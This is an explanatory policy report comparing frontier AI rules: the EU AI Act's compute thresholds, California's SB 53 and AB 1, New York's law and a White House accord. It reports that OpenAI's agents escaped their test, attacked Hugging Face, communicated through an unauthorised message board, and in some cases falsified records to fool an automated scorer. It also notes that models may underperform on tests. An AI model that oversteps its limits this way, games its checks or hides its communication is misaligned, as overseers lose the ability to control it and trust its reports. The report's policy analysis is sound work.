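Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the competition law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. A court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum, but an order to change its practices is probably the greatest threat to OpenAI.

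Neither duty depends on a model's release, so existing law may cover risks that release rules miss. But this approach is slow, and a judge decides what a safe test would have looked like only after the harm has happened. Neither law was written with AI in mind, unlike California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to report certain safety incidents.

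## Choosing which models the law covers: the EU AI Act

Unlike the laws behind California's lawsuit, the European Union's AI Act sets duties for AI developers in advance, so it has to specify which models those duties cover. Developers of any general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Much heavier duties apply to models "with systemic risk", roughly those whose abilities could cause serious harm across the Union.

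### How a model comes under the stricter rules

The European Commission's *Article 51* (consolidated text of July 2026) says that a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged by tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that make up nearly all the work of training. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) calls this an initial threshold for capturing the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing.

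The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the condition, or after learning that it will. The developer can argue at the same time that the model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that these arguments must concern what the model can do. An argument based on poor benchmark results might therefore succeed, while one based on having few customers presumably would not. If the evidence is unconvincing, the model stays under the stricter rules. Anthropic similarly applied stricter rules to Claude Opus 4 when it could not rule out that the model was dangerous.

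The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law if better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. It had not done so by July 2026, and that year's package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, did not change the threshold either.

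### What the developers must do

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to test them, including by attacking them, but does not specify how much testing is enough. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against intruders.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

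That chapter requires a safety framework and a report on each model before release, normally with testing by outsiders. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But companies still make the most important judgement, which is how much risk is acceptable, as they did under the voluntary frameworks.

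The Code is more demanding about who is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles that a company must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The company must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. With these roles in place, a named risk owner would have had to make OpenAI's decision to continue its test after the alert of 27 June, though holding the role would not in itself have made that person more willing to stop an expensive test.

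It is less clear whether the Act would have covered that test. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies that the Act may still cover models they never release. OpenAI can reasonably argue that the exclusion applies to its research model, but not to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, because it sells that model.

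### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the duties did not take effect until 2 August 2025, and the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Developers therefore had two years before they faced any penalty. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. The Omnibus gave other companies even longer by postponing the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

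Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and order corrective measures (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, a much stronger deterrent than California's $2,500 per violation.

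The office is small for the job. Its unit for evaluating models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Enforcement began less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post.

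On 24 August the office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told these companies to "get their house in order". He also mentioned the Commission's power to recall a model, which the Commission had not previously raised in public over specific incidents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

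By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the number of incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several campaign groups urge the EU to go further, with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. So far, the publicly known steps had been questions and warnings. Ordinary users would notice the rules mainly if a company delayed a European launch or the Commission withdrew a model they relied on.

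### How to count the operations

A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers: how many parameters the model has and how many tokens of text it trains on. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much work again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

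training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was almost exactly this size. Such a model is well above the EU threshold but uses only about a third of the 10^26 FLOP specified in California's SB 53.

An outsider who knows the hardware can check the result. A leading 2024 chip could perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 16,000 chips would finish training the example model in about 65 days.

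The formula counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many recent models are a fraction of the total. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion at a time. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, although V3 was among the strongest open-weight models when it came out in December 2024. The formula also covers only the main training run, while the Act counts cumulative compute, including later training and the generation of artificial training data. A model slightly below the threshold after its main run may therefore still exceed it.

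### Why count compute at all

Compute is one of the few things about a model that a developer knows before training, when there is no model yet to run capability tests on. The example model would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 4.2 trillion tokens, 28% of the way through training. Its developer would know this before starting, because it has to reserve the chips and prepare the data. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Act's recitals make the same point. A regulator can therefore ask about safety plans and security while the model is still in training.

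The threshold also exempts small developers without anyone having to examine them. Toner and Fist, summarising workshops held in 2023, observed that the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. This protection is now weaker at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the final training run for a model at that threshold would cost about $14 million, compared with about $140 million at 10^26 FLOP. The EU rule may therefore cover a well-funded start-up, though still not a university department.

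Samar Ansari of the University of Chester points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that governments rely on companies to report their own training compute. Cloud providers keep billing records, and software has identified AI training from power and network use with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested the software against a customer trying to evade detection. A developer that uses its own data centre is harder to check than one that rents. The groups that wrote to EU leaders in November want the EU to build the capacity to check companies' statements about compute.

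### What the count misses

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, a model as capable as the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP example would need 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 4 × 10^24 after two. The second figure is below the EU threshold, so the presumption would not apply to that model even though it would be just as dangerous.

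The best recent evidence of this comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that figure includes the training after the main run. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, adds that because Kaplan said only "most", the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP might therefore catch the strongest Claude models but miss many others.

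This matters because the EU had been under pressure to raise its threshold to that level. Ansari reports that compute for frontier training had been doubling about every six months. At that pace, training compute grows tenfold about every 20 months, and a fixed threshold covers a growing number of unremarkable models. Erben and colleagues therefore recommended 10^26 for the EU, with periodic reviews.

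Anthropic has instead moved toward a lower threshold. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), said that the company had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June had recommended 10^25 for large developers. In his view, relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. He also expected the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That comparison is a guess, since he cannot see rivals' data, but a company has little reason to exaggerate something that brings more of its own models under regulation. On this evidence, the EU should keep its current threshold, because raising it would exempt some of the most capable models along with some harmless ones.

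Developers can get the same result with less compute through distillation, in which a large "teacher" model writes training material for a smaller "student", which picks up much of the teacher's skill. Suppose a student has 30 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of them written by the 400-billion-parameter model as teacher. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the teacher's writing adds 0.8 × 10^24. The total is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the EU threshold, unless the regulator also counts the compute used to train the teacher. How much of a dangerous skill the student picks up depends on the skill and the training material, so a low total does not show whether the student is dangerous.

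Developers can also use more compute when a model runs, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers immediately, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can make repeated attempts. The hundredfold reduction is illustrative, and the real figure probably varies a great deal. Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to confirm, as in hacking, where an exploit either works or fails. The computation that OpenAI's agents used to attack Hugging Face doesn't appear in any training total.

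A threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it. Toner and Fist compare this with the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into smaller ones. AI companies could use distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, to stay below the threshold. Distillation also has obvious commercial uses, so a regulator would find it hard to tell avoidance from ordinary engineering.

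### Other ways to choose

Measured capability is closer to the risks the law is meant to address. A regulator could apply the stricter rules to any model that passes a set of tests for hacking or biology, however little compute it used. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose a broader version in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), defining frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best. But a regulator learns the results only after training, and someone has to pay for the tests. Some models also score below their real ability, and a threshold on many existing biology tests would cover almost every new model.

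A law could instead base its coverage on the developer. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is easy to audit and gives some indication of who can afford compliance, but it is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded laboratory with no product could build a dangerous model while earning no revenue.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that software progress needs both computing power for experiments and ideas from people or AI systems, and that this favours rules based on a developer's total research compute. Such a rule would apply to a company before it had trained or released any particular model. But it would also cover companies doing large amounts of harmless research, and it would miss a small team that adapts somebody else's open-weight model.

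The table applies four simple rules to five invented models. The first three models are dangerous and the last two are not. The revenue rule covers any general-purpose model from a company whose revenue is above the limit.

| Invented model | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Passes a test for dangerous abilities | Developer's revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory's leading model, 6 × 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Missed | Covered | Covered |
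| Start-up's distilled model with expert hacking skills, 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP | Missed | Missed | Covered | Missed |
| Large laboratory's new model that scores below its real ability, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| Large company's ageing, harmless model, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Wrongly covered | Rightly left out | Rightly left out | Wrongly covered |
| Bank's model for drafting letters, 10^23 FLOP | Rightly left out | Rightly left out | Rightly left out | Wrongly covered |

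Every rule makes at least one mistake, and whether combining them helps depends on how they are combined. Requiring both 10^25 FLOP and high revenue exempts small firms, but it misses the start-up's model and still covers the ageing one. Covering any model that meets either the 10^25 threshold or the capability test catches all three dangerous models and wrongly includes only the ageing one. The second combination seems better, because a wrongly included developer faces tests and paperwork, while a missed model might help someone attack a hospital.

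The EU's design is close to that combination but also lets developers seek exemptions. The developer of the ageing model could present its test results and ask for one, and the Commission could designate the start-up's model, so on paper the Act gets all five right. In practice, the start-up's model is the hard one. Its developer is formally supposed to notify the Commission if the model has high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute, but without a number to check, a small company could easily overlook this duty or convince itself that it doesn't apply. The AI Office would then have to find the model on its own, among the many that never come near 10^25 FLOP.

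## Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents: California's SB 53

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires much less of developers than the EU's AI Act. The largest developers must publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents, but no official decides whether the plan is good enough. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

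### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Exactly a year before he signed SB 53, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They would also have needed the ability to switch such a model off.

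Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to how the bill chose its targets. He argued that selecting models by their cost and computing power could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The bill would also have applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it for something risky. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue for regulating uses.

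Newsom then commissioned a group of experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they wrote, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the government gets some means of checking them. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* explains that he expanded SB 53 in July 2025 to follow this advice.

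SB 53 left out safety procedures before training, annual outside audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the shutdown requirement, and penalties calculated as a percentage of computing cost, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills in other states also moved from liability towards transparency, and thought this was partly a response to the fight over SB 1047. Industry lobbying also weakened SB 53, according to Winshell (2025) in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

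SB 53 keeps SB 1047's compute threshold of 10^26 operations, even though the threshold was Newsom's main complaint. A developer whose harmless model is covered by mistake now faces some paperwork instead of audits and possible liability. The milder rules answer half of Newsom's objection, but they don't reduce the risk from small, dangerous models, which the law still doesn't cover.

### Whom the law covers, and against what

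*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the text of the law, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The developer must have used that much computing power itself, so the law apparently doesn't cover a start-up that adapts someone else's open-weight model. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates.

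SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form doesn't count, and neither does a fall in a company's share price.

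The condition about human oversight leaves a large gap. If criminals directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid and caused $2 billion of damage, the damage would be well above the limit. But the attack would seem to fall outside the definition, because people supervised the model throughout and it didn't evade anyone's control. Yet this kind of use was a large part of what worried Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview. For biological weapons, the law does cover a model that only helps people.

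### What developers must do

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover internal deployment, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

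Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

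Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The term covers:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
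- a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can apply when nobody has been hurt and the damage is modest.

The law forbids retaliation against employees who warn the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed it. "Illusion" is a little strong, because other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, including the right to report breaches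 of SB 53. They have less protection if they report a danger that breaks no law. An engineer who maintained the software service that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board might have been in that position.

SB 53 sets penalties only for large developers, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The maximum is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest of these companies and far less for the biggest. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53.

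### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 went further than SB 53 by prohibiting developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that later amendments would bring it closer to SB 53, and those amendments removed the ban. The main difference for developers now is that they have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. New York's act also creates an office to oversee developers and sets penalties of up to $3 million for each repeat violation. Developers' duties under the act begin in January 2027.

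Illinois enacted its law in mid-2026. The consultancy KPMG (2026) describes it as based on the other two, so a company that complies with both already has much of the necessary material.

### The first year

The largest developers had little to write from scratch because they already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The legislature acknowledged this in SB 53 but found their reporting inconsistent and sometimes insufficient. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the law in December 2025, shortly before it took effect. OpenAI's existing framework soon became the subject of a dispute.

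In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage of safety research, in models with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). The model had reached that risk level, but the Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put the safeguards in place before release. OpenAI disputes the accusation. In September the group made a second complaint (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but the group said it had not done so for its Astra models.

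Both complaints concern OpenAI's own promises. Before 2026, a company that broke such a promise risked embarrassment and perhaps a claim that it had misled the public. Now breaking the promise can itself violate the law. But someone has to enforce that law, and in early December the attorney general's office was still monitoring compliance, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. When the state sued OpenAI in November, it relied on consumer protection and public nuisance law.

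The incident reports are harder to assess because they are confidential. The law exempts them from California's public records rules, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised totals until 2027.

### Why the Hugging Face attack was not reportable

The attack on Hugging Face came during the reporting rules' first summer. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar but separate escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, and these did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

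Snow's reading is defensible. Nobody was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The clause on deception comes closest to applying, since some agents falsified records of what they had done and OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke that. But as far as investigators could tell, the false records were meant to fool an automated scorer, not the people monitoring the agents. The research model may also have been below the compute threshold, in which case the law would not have covered it.

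The attack was an unsupervised cyberattack by a model outside its developer's control, which fits the definition of catastrophic risk in everything but the amount of harm. Near misses like this are especially useful to a regulator because they reveal a weakness while it is still easy to fix, but SB 53 doesn't cover most of them.

A shorter deadline would not have helped by itself. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day, two weeks before a 15-day deadline would have expired. A report would have been useful on 27 June, when staff traced an alert to agents using an unauthorised message board. A 15-day deadline starting then would have expired on 12 July, the second day of the attack. New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, early enough for someone to step in, but only if the law had counted the message board as an incident. A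 rule that covered every odd event in testing would send the office too many reports. A narrower rule might cover cases where an agent gets out of its sandbox or communicates through a channel its developer has not approved.

The Carnegie Endowment returned to SB 53 in November 2026 with a guide to putting the law into practice, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). *Trust but Verify* recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, strengthen the network of people and organisations able to evaluate models, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, which SB 53 does not mention. It describes the law as a critical first step that will mainly produce evidence for later rules. By that standard the summer was a partial success, because the gap became obvious within eight months. But the evidence came from OpenAI's own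 disclosure and from outside investigators, not from a report under SB 53.

### Did disclosure change what companies did?

Transparency could lead a company to take more care over a plan that outsiders will read, keep a promise because breaking it is now illegal, or hesitate to weaken a safeguard if it has to explain why. Any of these effects would be hard to detect because, as the legislature itself found, the leading companies already had frameworks.

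OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is the best candidate so far for a case where SB 53 influenced a company's decision. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Astra had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and that OpenAI had paused some internal work on it until stronger security controls were in place. A published framework is supposed to produce this kind of decision, and SB 53 had made OpenAI's framework binding. But the pause came less than a month after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which gave the company enough reason to be cautious even without the law.

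Some evidence also suggests that SB 53 has not had a large effect. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, which regularly assesses nine leading AI companies, warned in the summer that many of them were quietly retreating from safety commitments. SB 53 allows large developers to do this if they publish the change with a justification. The law's requirement to plan for models that get around oversight also did not prevent the Hugging Face attack, though that requirement applies only to models above the threshold.

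So the law has probably done more to record what companies do than to change it. It did give outsiders published frameworks to check companies against, and the Midas Project used them. Whether companies take their frameworks more seriously may depend on the outcome of the first complaint the attorney general pursues. If the worst penalty is $1 million, a company racing its rivals could treat it as a minor business expense.

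### Is the law light enough?

SB 53 prescribes no particular standards, according to a September 2025 California Assembly committee analysis. Developers only have to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics still think the requirement could be unduly burdensome and hold back innovation.

The cost to the companies looks small. If, for illustration, compliance takes ten full-time employees who each cost $400,000 a year, the total is $4 million. That is 0.8% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million line, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. Much of this work would happen anyway, because the companies already write system cards and the EU requires similar documents. Ordinary users lose almost nothing, because SB 53 doesn't forbid any release, block any question or make anyone prove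 who they are.

Small developers have even less reason to object. An amendment in July 2025 added a $100 million revenue threshold to spare start-ups, according to an earlier California Assembly analysis, and the final law raised it to $500 million. A company below that threshold has to publish the basic release report, report incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules. It is also unlikely to be short of money, since a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million.

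The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports the law's limited scope but warns that the reports it requires could become a formality, citing the quarterly summaries that companies must file even when nothing has changed. The burden is lighter than it seems, because the law lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule. The foundation also says the summaries are useful only if the Office of Emergency Services has people who can analyse them, and that condition is harder to meet.

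The strongest complaint about cost is that SB 53 is one of a growing number of state laws. Michigan and Massachusetts have considered frontier bills too, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* discusses the burden of this patchwork. The added burden depends on how the laws differ. When one state allows 15 days for a report and another allows 72 hours, a company can follow the stricter rule everywhere, and the second law adds little more than another form. Differing definitions are more troublesome. If five states each count different events as incidents, lawyers have to check every event against five lists in the middle of an emergency. Contradictory laws would be worse still, but the three in force or about to take effect are similar enough that KPMG thinks they could become a national standard in practice.

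The states have tried to limit the problem. SB 53 overrides newer local rules on the same subject in California. All three states also let developers meet some duties by following an equivalent federal standard, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. California allows this only for incident reporting, and only once the Office of Emergency Services has approved the federal rule. It doesn't let companies comply with SB 53 by following New York's law, though allowing that would do more to reduce the paperwork until Congress acts.

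*Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. It comes from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that usually favours free markets. Supporters of light regulation can cite it, though "starting point" leaves room for more demanding rules later.

### The case that it is too weak

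The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks SB 53 is light because it leaves out the difficult requirements. Its paper *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without mandatory outside checks, the state will catch only fairly egregious violations. The paper also objects that the law doesn't require companies' commitments to be adequate. A company could announce that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant, and it could drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new policy without it.

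SB 53 requires a large developer to give its reasons for a material change to its safety plan, but the state cannot reject those reasons. Anthropic had wanted the law to reward good safeguards, which SB 53 does not do. No major developer has published an empty plan, probably because customers, employees and the press would notice. Vague plans are a more realistic danger, because a company can comply with a vague promise in many ways, and an outsider who suspects a breach has little basis for showing one.

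Verification seems the more urgent of the two problems. Anyone who reads a weak framework can see that it is weak, but they can't see that a company's account of a test is false. The ban on misleading statements is of little use if nobody outside the company can identify them. According to the state, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of the losses of control that it reported to California.

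OpenAI, which once fought SB 53, now wants California to strengthen it. The company is under investigation and so has an interest in looking cooperative, and stricter rules would also bind its competitors. Still, its request makes it harder to argue that rules stricter than SB 53 would be too much for the industry.

### AB 1: adding outside evaluators

On 7 December 2026, the first day of the new legislative session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. SB 53 had been in effect for less than a year, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). In *RTFB*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) describes AB 1 as SB 53 with real enforcement and embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access to a developer's models and records.

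The state would assign these evaluators to large developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Developers would have to assess and address severe threats both before using a model internally and before releasing it. Recursive self-improvement would become one of the catastrophic risks. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders suspending a model's training, use or release.

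| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force) | AB 1 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Above 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Outside checks | Annual audits | None required, but large developers must describe how they use outside assessors | Evaluators assigned by the state |
| Stopping a model | Developer must be able to shut it down | No requirement | State can order a suspension |

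AB 1 would therefore restore much of what SB 1047 contained and go further in some respects. The lower compute threshold would match the EU's and probably cover many of the Claude models that SB 53 misses. The evaluators would address the lack of verification. An evaluator at OpenAI in June might have heard about the message board within days, and might have been less willing than the on-call staff to let the test continue. The power to suspend training would also apply to models that a company never intends to release.

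SB 53 would no longer be a light law if it let the state suspend released models. A suspension would affect every customer who relied on the model, including those doing nothing dangerous. How much it disrupted legitimate users would depend on how often the state used the power and how quickly it could lift an order. The office would also need staff who can judge a technical emergency within hours, which may be hard to arrange, since even the EU's evaluation unit has only 36 people.

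Attorney General Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project are sponsoring the bill, and the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, is a co-author. Several researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed it in a personal capacity. Mowshowitz strongly endorses it, though he expects legislators to fix some technical problems first. Legislators also have a more aggressive bill to consider, SB 27, which could limit the pace of AI research. The session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, and Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, will soon hand over to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra.

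## Outside auditors inside the companies: the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (which later White House statements list as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. In it, the six companies promised Trump that they would bring in outside assessors of their own choosing. Under AB 1, a bill that appeared ten weeks later, California would assign evaluators to the largest AI developers.

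The accord creates no legal duties, though its text leaves room for laws later. As Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed for Anthropic but told reporters it was only "a start".

### Four layers of control

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers. First, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats. It should also make sure its models do not break into outside systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they reveal. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls.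 Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

The first layer includes training, so the accord covers models that a company never releases, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The accord barely affects ordinary users, since it blocks no questions and delays no release by itself. The burden falls on the companies, which spend staff time on it and let outside auditors see their secrets.

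### Deadlines for hiring, but not for finishing

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the signatories met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they agreed each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each should have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The White House also said the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post).

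The first promises therefore fall due three months after signing. That is fast compared with the EU's AI Act, which gave developers two years before they faced a penalty. But Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on New Year's Eve and hold its board review in January, before the auditor has found anything, so the directors would be reviewing mostly the company's own account of itself.

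The accord also gives no outsider the power to stop a release. An auditor can report a problem and the board committee can press managers to fix it, but the company decides whether to go ahead. Each company writes its own minimum standards, although the signatories have agreed to meet regularly and develop common ones. The December statement promises monitoring in "critical areas" but does not specify them.

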